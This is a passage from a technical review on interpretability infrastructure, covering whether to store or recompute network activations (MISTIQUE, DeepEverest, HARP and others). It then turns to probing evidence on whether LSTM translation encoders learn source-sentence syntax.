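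Still, the default benchmark query needs 87 billion multiplications, which a good matrix library can do in seconds on an ordinary processor. Sellam and colleagues say correlation is slow because it must be computed for every pair, which suggests that their baseline did not use the matrix method. If it had, scoring would have been much faster, and early stopping would have saved less time. The matrix method is also exact, so it avoids sampling error. Streaming and caching would still be useful, because the network and the parser would still have to run.

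The database comparison has a similar limitation. DeepBase trained its classifiers on a GPU, while PostgreSQL and MADLib ran on ordinary processors, so part of the ratio reflects the hardware. PostgreSQL also stores tables row by row, and the benchmark does not include a database that stores each column separately, which would avoid the row headers and let a query read only the columns it needs. The benchmark also does not test data too large for memory, the case that motivates using a database. The activations for 1,024 units take 3.6 GB at four bytes each, and the machines had 32 GB of memory.

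The synthetic SQL data suit DeepBase in some ways. All the queries come from the same grammar, so any block of shuffled records resembles any other, and scores converge quickly. Real text varies by author and subject, and many of its labels are rare. The hypotheses also share one parse, so adding another takes almost no extra time. A library that combined a tagger, several dictionaries and a language model would have to run each of them, so the hypothesis evaluation time b would grow with every addition. None of these optimisations helped in the experiment on a translation encoder, which had one hypothesis function and a small dataset.

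In the benchmark, Sellam and colleagues report how the run time changes with the tolerance, but not how far the scores from a query stopped early are from those on the full dataset. For correlation, a user could easily check this by computing the scores on all 58 blocks and seeing whether the proportion of early scores off by more than 0.025 was close to the promised 5%. The proportion would probably be higher for hypotheses that mark long spans, because neighbouring symbols are dependent.

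## Is it better to store activations or to run the network again?

DeepBase keeps hypothesis values in memory for reuse, but activations are far larger and go out of date whenever the network's weights change. A system can store activations once and read them back for every query, or run the network again each time. Storing is worthwhile when enough queries reuse the same activations.

### Reading or re-running

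*MISTIQUE* (Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that automatically chooses between storing activations and running the network again. Its main example is the image classifier VGG16, run on 50,000 small images. The activations from ten snapshots taken during training take up 350 GB even after compression, while the images take up 170 MB.

They group diagnostic queries by how many rows (inputs) and columns (units) each one uses, and count fewer than 100 as few:

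| Rows | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | One unit's activations on one image |
| Many | Few | How many ships the network took for frogs |
| Few | Many | How well the network does on images similar to a given one |
| Many | Many | The correlation of every unit with pixels labelled "lamp" |

Inspection queries belong in the last row, which needs the most data.

To answer a query about layer i on n inputs, MISTIQUE estimates two times:

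t_rerun = t_load + n · x / ρ + (n / b) · Σ_(s≤i) f_s

t_read = n · a_i / ρ_d

Here t_load is the time to load the model, x is the size of one input, and ρ is the disk's read speed. The network processes inputs in batches of b, and f_s is the time layer s takes to process one batch. In the second formula, a_i is the stored size of one input's activations at layer i, and ρ_d is the speed of reading and decompressing them.

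Re-running the network takes longer for deeper layers, because it has to compute all the layers before them. The time to read stored activations depends only on the layer's size. For VGG16's last layer, reading was 60 to 210 times faster than re-running, and for layer 11 it was 2 to 42 times faster. Re-running was up to 2.5 times faster for some queries on layer 1, which produces the most data and needs the least computation.

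To decide whether a layer is worth storing, MISTIQUE computes

γ = (t_rerun − t_read) · q / S

where q is the number of queries on that layer so far and S is the layer's size on disk. The result is the number of seconds saved per gigabyte. MISTIQUE stores the layer once γ passes a threshold that the user sets.

### A break-even calculation

Running VGG16 on all 50,000 images takes 19 seconds. Running it and storing every layer in MISTIQUE's default format takes 56 seconds. If reading the last layer is 60 times faster than a full run, each read takes about 0.3 seconds. The total times for k queries on that layer are then

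re-running: 19k

storing: 56 + 0.3k

Storing the activations and rerunning the network take the same total time at k = 56 / 18.7 ≈ 3 queries. With a more precise 8-bit format, the run that stores the activations takes 379 seconds, and it takes more than 20 queries for the two times to be equal.

Storing activations is harder to justify when disk space is taken into account. The default format takes up 58 GB for ten snapshots, or 5.8 GB each. If MISTIQUE stores the whole network, a query on the last layer saves 18.7 seconds, or only 3.2 seconds per gigabyte. A user who wants to save 1,000 seconds per gigabyte would have to run about 310 such queries. But the last layer has only ten numbers per image, which take up 2 MB at four bytes each, so storing just that layer saves over 9,000 seconds per gigabyte with a single query. It therefore makes sense to decide layer by layer whether to store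 activations.

Vartak and colleagues left recurrent networks to future work, but their cost model suggests that storing activations suits LSTMs. An LSTM layer with 500 units needs about 2,000 multiplications for each activation, while VGG16's first layer needs only 27 because each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. A recurrent network also has to read each text in order, so a GPU cannot process all positions at once. Storage is modest by comparison, since the 1,000 units of the OpenNMT encoder produce 4 KB per word, or 4 GB for a corpus of a million words.

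### What compression loses

MISTIQUE saves space by storing activations less precisely. These are the sizes for ten snapshots of a small image network that Vartak and colleagues trained from scratch:

| Format | Size |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 242 GB |
| 16 bits per activation | 128 GB |
| 8 bits per activation | 72 GB |
| Average of each 2 × 2 block of an activation map | 39 GB |
| One average for the whole map | 2.5 GB |

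The 2 × 2 average is the default and accounts for the roughly sixfold saving reported for deep networks. It works because neighbouring parts of an image tend to be alike. The equivalent for text, averaging neighbouring symbols, would blur the exact point where a phrase begins or ends.

The 8-bit format sorts activations into 256 bins and would suit text better than the 2 × 2 average. Vartak and colleagues tested both formats by looking up the 50 images most similar to a given one, using the activations of VGG16's layer 11. The 8-bit format returned 94% of the correct images, and the 2 × 2 average returned 74%. But 8-bit activations take six times as long to read, because the system has to convert them back.

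MISTIQUE can also store one bit per activation, recording whether it exceeded a threshold. That is enough to compute a Jaccard score, but the user cannot change the threshold later.

The other way to save space is to avoid storing the same column twice. MISTIQUE detects identical columns and, for ordinary data pipelines, also compresses similar columns together. For 50 pipelines that predict errors in house-price estimates, this cut storage from 67 GB to 611 MB. Deep networks rarely have similar columns. VGG16 was an exception because its first 13 layers were frozen, so all ten snapshots had the same activations there, and storage fell from 58 GB to 6 GB. This method would save almost no space for a recurrent network in which every layer is being trained.

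### An index for the strongest activations

A user who wants only the inputs that activate certain units most strongly does not need every activation. *DeepEverest* stores roughly where each activation falls and computes exact values only for promising inputs. For each unit, it sorts the inputs by activation and divides the list into partitions of equal size. With eight partitions, it needs three bits per input to store the partition number, instead of 32 for the activation. It also stores the lowest and highest activation in each partition.

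Suppose there are 8,000 inputs, and a unit's top partition holds the 1,000 with activations from 0.7 to 1.0. To find the ten inputs that excite the unit most, the system runs the network on only those 1,000. For a group of units, it starts with the top partition of each one and uses the partition limits to set the threshold for stopping. A second index stores the exact activations of the inputs that excite each unit most.

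The indexes take up less than 20% of the space of full storage and made individual queries up to 63 times faster. They work less well for large groups of units, because the system has to run the network on most of the data. If the units are independent, the share of inputs in the top partition of at least one of m units is 1 − (7/8)^m, which is 12.5% for one unit and 74% for ten.

Recurrent networks add a problem, because computing the activation on one symbol requires running the network on every earlier symbol in the record. If the eighth of symbols that activate a unit most were scattered at random across 30-symbol records, 98% of the records would contain at least one of them, so the system would have to run nearly all the text again. Indexing each record by its highest activation would avoid this.

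The index helps little with annotation queries, because a correlation depends on every symbol, including those where the unit's activation is low. But the partition numbers alone would be enough to compute a single unit's Jaccard score if the threshold lies on a partition boundary.

### Storing everything for a few inputs

Mehta and colleagues store all the activations, but only for a sample of the inputs. To choose the sample, they need just the last hidden layer's activations for the whole dataset, which are 84 numbers per handwritten digit and 64 per galaxy. They train a classifier on these numbers and use it to calculate, for each image x and its predicted class A,

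P(A | x) / P(not A | x)

A low ratio means the image is close to the boundary between classes. The sample takes 70% of its images from the low end and the rest from the high end. Accuracy rose as the share of boundary images grew, and levelled off at about 70%.

Short rankings were less reliable than the top-100 lists. A 5% sample recovered at best 80% of the ten most activated units for the digits and 57% for the galaxies.

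This method is hard to apply to translation encoders, which do not sort their input words into a few classes and so have no obvious boundaries. The sample also contains too many inputs that are difficult for the network, so a correlation computed on it could differ from the correlation on the full text. For annotation queries, it is safer to read randomly shuffled blocks until the scores settle, as DeepBase does.

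### One bit per activation during training

In *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries* (2026), Paul, Quadir and colleagues used PostgreSQL to monitor networks during training. Their system at the University of Houston stores whether each unit fired on each input, along with the predictions and the units' bias terms. It omits the weights, which take up far more space and change little from one step to the next.

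The user then inspects the network with ordinary SQL. One query compares each unit's on/off value with the one at the previous recorded step and counts the changes. On an income dataset, more than 91% of the 224 hidden units kept switching, which Paul and colleagues interpret as a sign that training had not settled. Another query finds the units in the last hidden layer that fire on most of the misclassified inputs. They have not tested whether acting on these signals improves training.

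Transferring the data to PostgreSQL added 16% to the training time on the largest of three datasets (208 seconds on top of 1,329) and 22% on the other two. All the networks were small, non-recurrent binary classifiers.

One-bit storage mainly reduces the amount of data transferred. The activation table has one row per unit, input and training step, and each row needs five id columns and a header. With four-byte ids, each row takes about 52 bytes to store one bit. One snapshot of all 32,561 inputs in the income dataset would take about 380 MB as table rows, compared with 0.9 MB as packed bits.

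Paul and colleagues say that recurrent layers would require extra columns, since the table has no place for a symbol's position in the text. LSTM units also have no natural definition of firing. The ReLU units in their networks output either zero or a positive number, but an LSTM's hidden state varies between −1 and 1. Someone would have to choose a cut-off, and applying it would discard the strength of the activation, which correlation uses.

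### Searching stored activations with an agent

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, store activations from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a current type of language model. They ran about 3,900 documents through it and saved one layer's activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), along with the surrounding text. The resulting 26 million vectors take up about 186 GB, at 3,584 numbers per vector and two bytes per number. They keep the vectors in Milvus, a database that searches for similar vectors, with an index that stays mostly on disk.

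Their system, HARP, is a language-model agent that investigates an activation vector without seeing the text that produced it. It works in a loop:

1. Retrieve the stored vectors most similar to the target and read the text around them.
2. Guess a theme that the texts share, and average the matching vectors to get a direction for it.
3. Remove that direction from the target vector and search again. If the theme has disappeared from the results, accept it and look for the next one.

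One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. A single search with HARP found the word or a closely related one 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a sparse autoencoder and 80% for an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

HARP was also the best of the three at detecting a named concept, scoring 0.89 against 0.88 for the oracle and 0.70 for the sparse autoencoder, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for this task the agent wrote 25 contrasting example sentences per concept and ran them through the network, so the result depends more on these new runs than on the stored vectors.

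Users can add text to the database without retraining anything. When HARP did badly on summaries of US bills, Balasubramanian and Feizi indexed legal documents, and its performance recovered. Each question takes a lot of computation, however, because the agent calls a language model several times. HARP also looks for directions across a whole layer, so it does not show what any single unit does.

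### What current toolkits do

Toolkits for training sparse autoencoders differ on whether to store activations. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the project page of EleutherAI's Sparsify library, the library computes activations as needed without saving them, while the SAELens library caches them on disk. Sparsify can therefore handle very large models and datasets without extra storage, but trying several settings on the same data takes longer.

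Large projects often store data. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models.

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The compressed activations take up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so it produced about 154 MB of activations per second. An ordinary solid-state drive can read several times faster than that, so if there is room for the data, reading stored activations is faster than running the network again, even for one layer of a huge model.

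Goodfire also had to keep track of which token produced each activation, because software that runs large models efficiently merges unrelated texts into one batch and splits long texts into pieces. In an annotation query, a tracking mistake would match activations with the wrong labels and make the scores meaningless.

### Which design suits which job?

Storing the activations of the inspected layers is best for repeated annotation queries on a finished network and a fixed corpus, because every new hypothesis needs the same activations. For an LSTM of the size common in 2018, they fit easily on a laptop, and they can be stored at 8 or 16 bits per value if space is short. Running the network again is better for a single query, especially if its scores settle after a few blocks of data, because the system can then stop before computing most of the activations.

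An index like DeepEverest's is best for finding the inputs that activate a few chosen units most strongly. A vector database suits searches that use a whole layer's activations at once, such as HARP's.

During training, each snapshot's activations are used for only a few queries before the weights change. A user with annotations can keep the hypothesis values, run each snapshot on the same small set of texts and save only the scores. A log that stores one bit per activation is useful for studying which units switch on and off, but in a recurrent network the user would first have to decide what counts as on.

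## Do translation encoders learn the syntax of the source sentence?

"Learning syntax" can mean that a classifier can predict a word's grammatical label from the encoder's states, that the sentence's parse tree can be rebuilt from those states, or that the translation model uses this information when it translates. Experiments published between 2016 and 2020 give strong evidence that the labels can be predicted, and they show that much of the tree can be rebuilt, at least for short sentences. There is very little evidence that translation models rely on either kind of information.

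### Predicting grammatical labels

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained two-layer LSTM networks with 1,000 units per layer to translate English into French or German. The networks had no attention, so the encoder's final state had to summarise the whole sentence. Shi and colleagues recorded the memory cells of the encoder (c_t, not h_t) and trained logistic regressions to predict five labels:

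- voice (active or passive)
- tense (past or not)
- the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase
- each word's part of speech
- the smallest phrase that contains each word

They also trained autoencoders, networks of the same design that only copy English sentences. In a first test on 1,000 sentences, a logistic regression classifier predicted voice with 92.8% accuracy from the English-to-French encoder and 82.7% from the autoencoder, compared with 82.8% from always answering "active". Yet the autoencoder copied sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 89, so its states must have contained enough information to work out the voice, even though the classifier could not extract it. Probe accuracy therefore depends on how easily the classifier can extract a property as well as on whether the states contain it.

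In the full comparison, the translation encoders and an encoder trained to output parse trees reached about 95% accuracy on voice and tense. The autoencoders again did no better than always guessing the most common answer. On the other three labels, every network beat that baseline, the translation encoders by much more than the autoencoders.

For the word labels, however, the baseline is weak. It gives every word the most common part of speech, which is singular noun. A program that looks up each word's usual tag does far better without any context. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, and Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, used this harder baseline. For encoders that translate English into German, their accuracies in per cent are:

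| Label | Study | Baseline | From encoder states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Blevins and colleagues | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech | Belinkov and colleagues | 90.1 | 95.8 |
| Smallest phrase around the word | Blevins and colleagues | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| CCG supertag | Belinkov and colleagues | 72.1 | 91.9 |
| Type of dependency link | Belinkov and colleagues | 67.1 | 93.4 |

CCG (combinatory categorial grammar) labels each word by what it combines with. The label of "in" in "in the capital" is PP/NP, because the word takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase. English has 1,272 such labels in this dataset. A linear classifier on the translation encoder came close to the 93.1% reached by a dedicated tagger from 2015.

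In the dependency test, the classifier receives the states of two words already known to be linked and only has to name their relation, such as "subject" or "object". The 93.4% score therefore doesn't measure whether the states reveal which words are linked.

Baseline accuracy on part-of-speech tagging is already high, which leaves little room for improvement. In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) trained encoders to translate English into five other languages, plus an English autoencoder, and predicted labels from the deepest of four layers. All five translation encoders beat the baseline on phrase labels but scored slightly below it on parts of speech. Chang and Rafferty suggest that parts of speech may be less useful for translation than other features.

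Their design could also explain the score. Their encoders read only from left to right, whereas Blevins and colleagues used bidirectional ones, which combine a forward LSTM with a backward one. Later words can help determine a word's tag, but a left-to-right encoder has not read them yet. Using the deepest layer could also have lowered the score, since other studies found tags easiest to predict from the first layer.

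### Characters, subwords and the target language

A network that treats each word as an indivisible symbol has little to go on when it meets a rare one. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, measured the effect with two-layer attention-based LSTMs trained on TED talks. They compared encoders that look up a vector for each whole word with encoders that build the vector from the word's characters. A small classifier with one hidden layer then predicted part-of-speech tags from the states. On hand-labelled text, its accuracy was:

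| Translation | Whole words | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 80.3% | 93.7% |
| Arabic to Hebrew | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| German to English | 87.7% | 94.6% |

For the Arabic-to-Hebrew encoder, using characters improved accuracy by 37.6 percentage points on words absent from the training data. Arabic marks the definite article with the prefix "Al-" and most plurals with a suffix, and a character-based network can learn both patterns. Much of this gain comes from knowledge of word structure rather than sentence structure.

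The score here also depends on the labels. The word-based Arabic-to-English encoder scored 89.6% on text labelled by an automatic tagger and 80.3% on hand-labelled text. The automatically labelled text was the translation data itself, while the hand-labelled text came from a separate treebank, where more words are likely to be unfamiliar.

In the journal study, Belinkov and colleagues found that characters were the best input for word structure, but subwords were better for dependency links and CCG labels. An extra layer closed the gap for a character-based Czech-to-English encoder and narrowed it for an English-to-German one.

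In the 2017 experiments, Arabic encoders trained to translate into English gave the best tags, followed by those trained to translate into German and then Hebrew. This is surprising because English has the simplest word forms of the three, and one might expect an encoder to represent more grammar when the target language has rich grammar. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the English system translated better. But translation quality cannot be the whole explanation, since an Arabic autoencoder reproduced its input very accurately and gave worse tags than any of the translation encoders.

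With more data, the target language has little effect on the syntax an encoder learns. Chang and Rafferty trained on the same set of about 11 million United Nations sentences for every target language. Accuracy on each kind of phrase label varied by less than two percentage points between Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The encoders also succeeded and failed on the same labels, with correlations above 0.98 between their per-label scores. Translation quality varied widely, with BLEU scores from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish.

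Belinkov and colleagues later revised the 2017 paper's results on the decoder. In the revised results, the decoder's states are almost as good for tagging as the encoder's, with accuracies of 86.7% and 89.6% for the Arabic and English pair. Removing attention lowered the encoder's accuracy to 74.1% but the decoder's only to 85.5%. This matters for interpreting the results of Shi and colleagues, whose encoders worked without attention and so had to fit the whole sentence into one vector.

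### Deeper layers and higher phrases

Shi and colleagues found that labels for single words were easier to predict from the lower of the encoder's two layers, while labels for the whole sentence, especially tense, were easier to predict from the upper one. Blevins and colleagues tested this pattern in more detail by predicting the labels of the phrases above each word in the syntax tree. In "I prefer a morning flight", the parent of "flight" is the noun phrase "a morning flight", its grandparent is the verb phrase "prefer a morning flight", and its great-grandparent is the whole sentence.

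Their translation encoder had four bidirectional LSTM layers. They trained a separate classifier with one hidden layer for each encoder layer and each label. Layer 0 is the word vector before any recurrent layer has processed it. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Label | Word's usual label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.2 | **92.7** | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
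| Parent | 81.9 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | **90.9** | 90.8 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | **77.8** |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | **67.5** |

Labels higher in the syntax tree are best predicted from higher layers of the encoder. Blevins and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in networks trained on parsing, on predicting the next word and on labelling who did what to whom. They suggest that each layer may build on the simpler syntax represented in the layer below it.

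In the translation encoder, almost the only change with depth is that labels higher in the parse tree become easier to predict. Part-of-speech accuracy falls by less than one point after the first layer, so the deeper layers keep nearly all of that information. Accuracy on the great-grandparent label rises by more than 11 points between layers 1 and 4 and is still rising at the top layer, so a fifth layer might have done better.

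These scores also do not show that the layers assemble a tree. Higher phrases span more words, so their labels require more context, and each layer can add more of it. The journal study supports this simpler explanation. Its classifiers were less accurate at naming the relation between two words when the words were far apart, with accuracy falling by as much as 25% in lower layers but by less than 5% in higher ones. The relations that gained most from depth, such as those between a main clause and a dependent clause, are typically long, while relations between a noun and its article gained little.

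The same study repeated the comparison with controls. A classifier using the states of layer 4 identified dependency relations with about 88% accuracy for translation encoders and about 80% for an English autoencoder. In networks with random weights, accuracy dropped sharply after layer 1, so stacking recurrent layers is not enough to produce the improvement with depth. A classifier that used all four layers did better than one that used any single layer, so the information is spread over the encoder even where one layer is best.

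### Repeating the tagging study with DeepBase

Sellam and colleagues used DeepBase to repeat the tagging analysis on the two-layer OpenNMT English-to-German encoder. They used 4,823 sentences to train the classifier, 636 to decide when to stop training and 544 to test it, with 24.2 words per sentence on average. For each part-of-speech tag, they computed the classifier's precision. (The DeepBase paper gives the number of tags as 46 in one place and 42 in another.)

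They then compared these scores with the output of the scripts that Belinkov's group published. DeepBase could not load the older models, so they trained a similar network for the scripts, and the two sets of scores came from separately trained networks. Across tags that covered at least 1.5% of the words, the scores had a correlation of 0.84.

The correlation is good evidence that DeepBase carries out the same analysis, but it adds little evidence about syntax. Some tags are easy for any classifier, since "the" is always a determiner, while "walked" can be a past tense or a participle. Two networks that had learned only word identity could both do well on determiners and badly on participles, and their scores would correlate. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so it would still be 1 if one network scored ten points lower on every tag. The comparison also left out rare tags,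 where the two networks were most likely to disagree because the classifier had few examples of each.

The DeepBase run took 55.1 minutes and the published scripts took 70. None of the main optimisations helped here, so the time saved came from storing activations. The scripts attach the classifier to the frozen translation network and rerun the whole network on each of at least 35 passes over the data. DeepBase ran the network once, in 38.3 minutes, and then trained the classifier on the stored activations in 7.4 minutes.

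DeepBase's extraction was slow. The three sets of sentences contain about 145,000 words, so it processed about 63 words per second. If the scripts spent most of their 70 minutes on 35 passes, each pass took about two minutes, roughly a twentieth of the time of DeepBase's single extraction. The speed-up was therefore small because DeepBase's extractor, although it ran only once, was much slower than the one the scripts ran many times. A user who tested more annotations on the same text would gain much more. With five separate annotations, the scripts would need nearly six hours and DeepBase about two, if each annotation took DeepBase the 16.8 minutes that remained after extraction.

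Sellam and colleagues then added seven hypotheses for phrases, including noun, verb and prepositional phrases, and ran further queries:

- Correlation with single units found units that follow periods and commas, and one unit that tracks the length of the sentence.
- An L2 classifier on all 1,000 units had far higher F1 scores on the trained encoder than on an untrained copy for noun phrases, verb phrases and several parts of speech, including adverbs, numbers and past-tense verbs.
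- An L1 classifier on each layer gave higher F1 scores for the lower layer on most hypotheses.

The last result agrees with the earlier studies on parts of speech. (DeepBase calls the lower recurrent layer "layer 0", while Blevins and Belinkov call it "layer 1".) But "most hypotheses" combines dozens of tags with seven phrase types, and Sellam and colleagues do not report the phrases separately. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern Blevins and colleagues describe, in which the upper layer captures phrase labels better. An encoder with only two layers is also a weak test of that pattern.

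### Recovering the tree

Accurate phrase labels are not enough to recover a tree. In both "She gave Mary books" and "She read mystery books", the last two words each have a noun phrase as parent, a verb phrase as grandparent and the sentence as great-grandparent, so the labels do not show whether the two words form one phrase or two.

Shi and colleagues tested tree structure directly. They froze each trained encoder and trained a new decoder to write out the parse tree of the sentence as a string of brackets and labels, using only the encoder's summary of the sentence. The training data had about 8.2 million sentences, most of them with trees from an automatic parser. They tested the decoders on 2,416 hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*:

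| The encoder had learned to | Usable trees | F1 on usable trees | Edit distance | F1 on shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output parse trees | 2,362 | 89.6 | 11.5 | 93.8 |
| translate into French | 1,093 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 86.6 |
| translate into German | 974 | 80.3 | 17.1 | 85.4 |
| copy English | 796 | 59.4 | 31.3 | 70.9 |
| copy scrambled English | 818 | 46.6 | 34.4 | 58.7 |

F1 here is calculated over whole phrases and given in per cent. The evaluation software can compute it only for trees with the same number of words as the sentence, and only 40% to 45% of the trees from the translation encoders met this condition. The edit distance is the average number of nodes to add, delete or rename to correct a tree, and it covers nearly all the sentences. The last column covers the 569 sentences for which every system produced a usable tree. These sentences average 12.5 words, compared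 with 23.5 for the full test set.

The decoder is powerful enough that it could learn a good deal of parsing from eight million examples, so Shi and colleagues base their conclusions on the differences between encoders. They point out that someone could get good trees even from an autoencoder by making it reproduce the sentence and running an ordinary parser on the result. The experiment measures how much easier the translation encoder's states make the task, and the gap of about 20 points over the English autoencoder is large. The result for long sentences is much weaker, since most of their trees did not have the right number of words.

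To see which structures were missing, Shi and colleagues sorted the wrong brackets in the 569 sentences by type and compared each encoder with the one trained to output parse trees. The biggest difference was in "sense confusion", where the main word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech and its phrase ends up in the wrong place or disappears. In one example, the decoder tagged "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, so the prepositional phrase was missing. This error was more than 16 times as common with the French encoder as with the parsing encoder. Most other types were up to about three times as common, including single-word phrases, wrong phrase labels and the boundaries of nouns. Attaching a prepositional phrase to the wrong word was only 1.4 times as common, but the parsing encoder also made that error often.

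Across the 11 error types, the tree decoder produced about 2.9 wrong brackets per sentence with the French encoder and 1.1 with the parsing encoder. Sense confusion accounts for half of the difference, so the decoder often lacked the information to make fine distinctions between words, even though part-of-speech tagging looks like the easiest test. On these short sentences, the decoder tagged 87% of words correctly with the French encoder and 96% with the parsing encoder.

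Blevins and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could detect a dependency link between two words from the hidden units. They paired each word once with the word it depends on and once with a random word from the same sentence, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier on the translation encoder reached 61% with layer 0, 73% with layer 1 and 63% with each of layers 2, 3 and 4. The one on the language model reached 80% with layer 3. In the translation encoder, dependency links were therefore easiest to detect near the bottom of the network, contrary to the trend Blevins and colleagues report for phrase labels.

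This also seems to conflict with the journal study, in which higher layers were better for dependencies. But in one test the classifier names a known link, and in the other it predicts whether a link exists. A deep state may clearly show that a word is a subject without identifying its verb. Neither study tested this explanation, and the networks and classifiers also differed.

#### Where the encoders fail

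Chang and Rafferty looked at the 50 sentences on which their classifiers did best at predicting great-grandparent labels and the 50 on which they did worst, averaged over the five foreign target languages:

| Feature | Best 50 sentences | Worst 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.9% | 31.0% |
| Average length in words | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| Infinitive phrases | 26 | 5 |
| Sentences with negation | 13 | 4 |
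| Sentences with an omitted "to be" or an appositive | 0 | 16 |
| Questions | 2 | 10 |
| Embedded sentence after its introducing phrase | 9 | 5 |
| Embedded sentence before its introducing phrase | 0 | 10 |

Chang and Rafferty conclude that the encoders rely on explicit cues. In an infinitive such as "to eat", the word "to" marks the structure. A verb can also be a cue, since "wished" usually introduces a sentence even when the writer leaves out "that". An appositive is a second noun phrase that describes the first, as in "Grant, the star baker". It means the same as "who is the star baker" but lacks the words "who is", which would mark a clause.

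Length complicates the comparison, because the worst sentences are more than twice as long and a longer sentence has more room for an appositive. Length cannot explain the infinitives and negations, which were more common in the shorter sentences. The left-to-right encoder could not have identified embedded sentences that come before their introducing phrase, as in "[sentence], said Alex", because the phrase that determines the label had not yet appeared.

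Chang and Rafferty compared the encoders with two other systems to find out whether recurrent networks in general have these limits. One was a four-layer LSTM trained directly to predict the labels. The other was a parser that used a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. The parser chooses the most probable tree for the words so far, and it learned from the trees of partial sentences because the networks also had to label each word before reading the rest.

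The LSTM did worse than the classifiers on the translation encoders for all three kinds of phrase label, probably because it had only about 160,000 words to learn from. But the two tended to do badly on the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.84 between their accuracies on individual sentences. The parser's correlation with the translation encoders was 0.61, about the same as that of the baseline that looks up each word's usual label (0.60). The parser was 7 to 9% less accurate than the recurrent networks overall, but 9% more accurate than the translation encoders on the worst 50 sentences.

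Chang and Rafferty interpret this as a sign that the recurrent design limits the syntax a network can learn. But part of the parser's 9% lead over the translation encoders comes from how Chang and Rafferty chose the sentences. They picked those on which the translation encoders had done worst, so any system with somewhat different errors would look better on them. Even the directly trained LSTM, which was worse overall, beat the translation encoders on these sentences by about 3%. The parser's remaining lead of about 6% over that LSTM is more informative, but the selection partly affects it too, because the LSTM's errors resemble those of the translation encoders.

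### Newer language models

Recent work on recurrent networks has mostly tested language models on grammar. Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, trained several networks for one pass over about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. They tested the networks on BLiMP, a set of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

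An LSTM with 512 units scored 67.8%, while a transformer with the GPT-2 design scored 58.7% after training on the same text. OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored 82.2%. The LSTM's lead therefore holds for small amounts of data and a single pass. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports that recurrent networks performed about as well as many transformers in a competition for models trained on about as much text as children encounter.

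Ueda and colleagues also tested echo state networks, which have random, fixed recurrent weights and in which only the output layer is trained. The largest, with 65,536 units, scored 60.5%. A network can therefore score modestly above chance on a syntax test without learning its recurrent weights, although the LSTM's higher score suggests that learning them helps.

These results agree with the older finding that recurrent networks learn some syntax from plain text. The experiments did not cover hidden states, translation or state-space models such as Mamba-2, so it is still unclear whether deeper layers also favour higher phrases in the newer recurrent designs.

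### Does the translator rely on syntax?

None of the probing results show that the translator uses the syntactic information. A classifier may find a pattern in the encoder's states that the decoder ignores. Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge this in the journal study, describing their evidence as correlational, not causal.

Comparing probe scores with translation quality does not settle whether translation networks use the syntax they learn. In the 2017 experiments, adding a second layer to an Arabic-to-Hebrew system raised the word-based version's BLEU score by about one point, but tags were harder to predict from the second layer than from the first. Chang and Rafferty's encoders had almost the same syntax scores and very different BLEU scores, though BLEU is hard to compare across target languages. Chang and Rafferty also cite several studies in which translation systems improved when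 given explicit syntactic information. Those studies suggest that syntax is useful for translation and that the networks had not learned all of it on their own, but not that the networks use the syntax they have learned.

Evidence from transformers is a further reason for caution. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) finds that scores from syntax probes do not consistently predict how 32 transformer language models behave on grammatical tests. Some probes designed to ignore syntax did predict performance on individual tests, so a match between one probe and one test is weak evidence that a model uses what the probe finds. The paper does not cover recurrent networks or translation, where the relationship could be different.

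A direct test of whether a translation network uses the information in its states has to change the states and see whether the translation changes. The journal study describes such an experiment by Bau and colleagues (2019), who found individual units that carry tense, number or gender and altered their activations. They could change the tense of the translation fairly reliably, but number and gender less so. This is some evidence that the networks use the tense information in these units. But tense is a property of a verb, and the experiment did not alter noun phrases, verb phrases or the links between words.

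## Is a syntactic feature held by one unit, a few or a whole layer?

The experiment that changed a translation's tense did so by altering single units, so at least one grammatical feature seems to be held by very few units. In LSTMs, single units closely track comments, brackets and full stops, and in one language model two of the 1,300 units encode whether a distant subject is singular or plural. Broad word classes such as verbs involve many more units, though the number is hard to pin down because it depends on the counting method.

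### Single units

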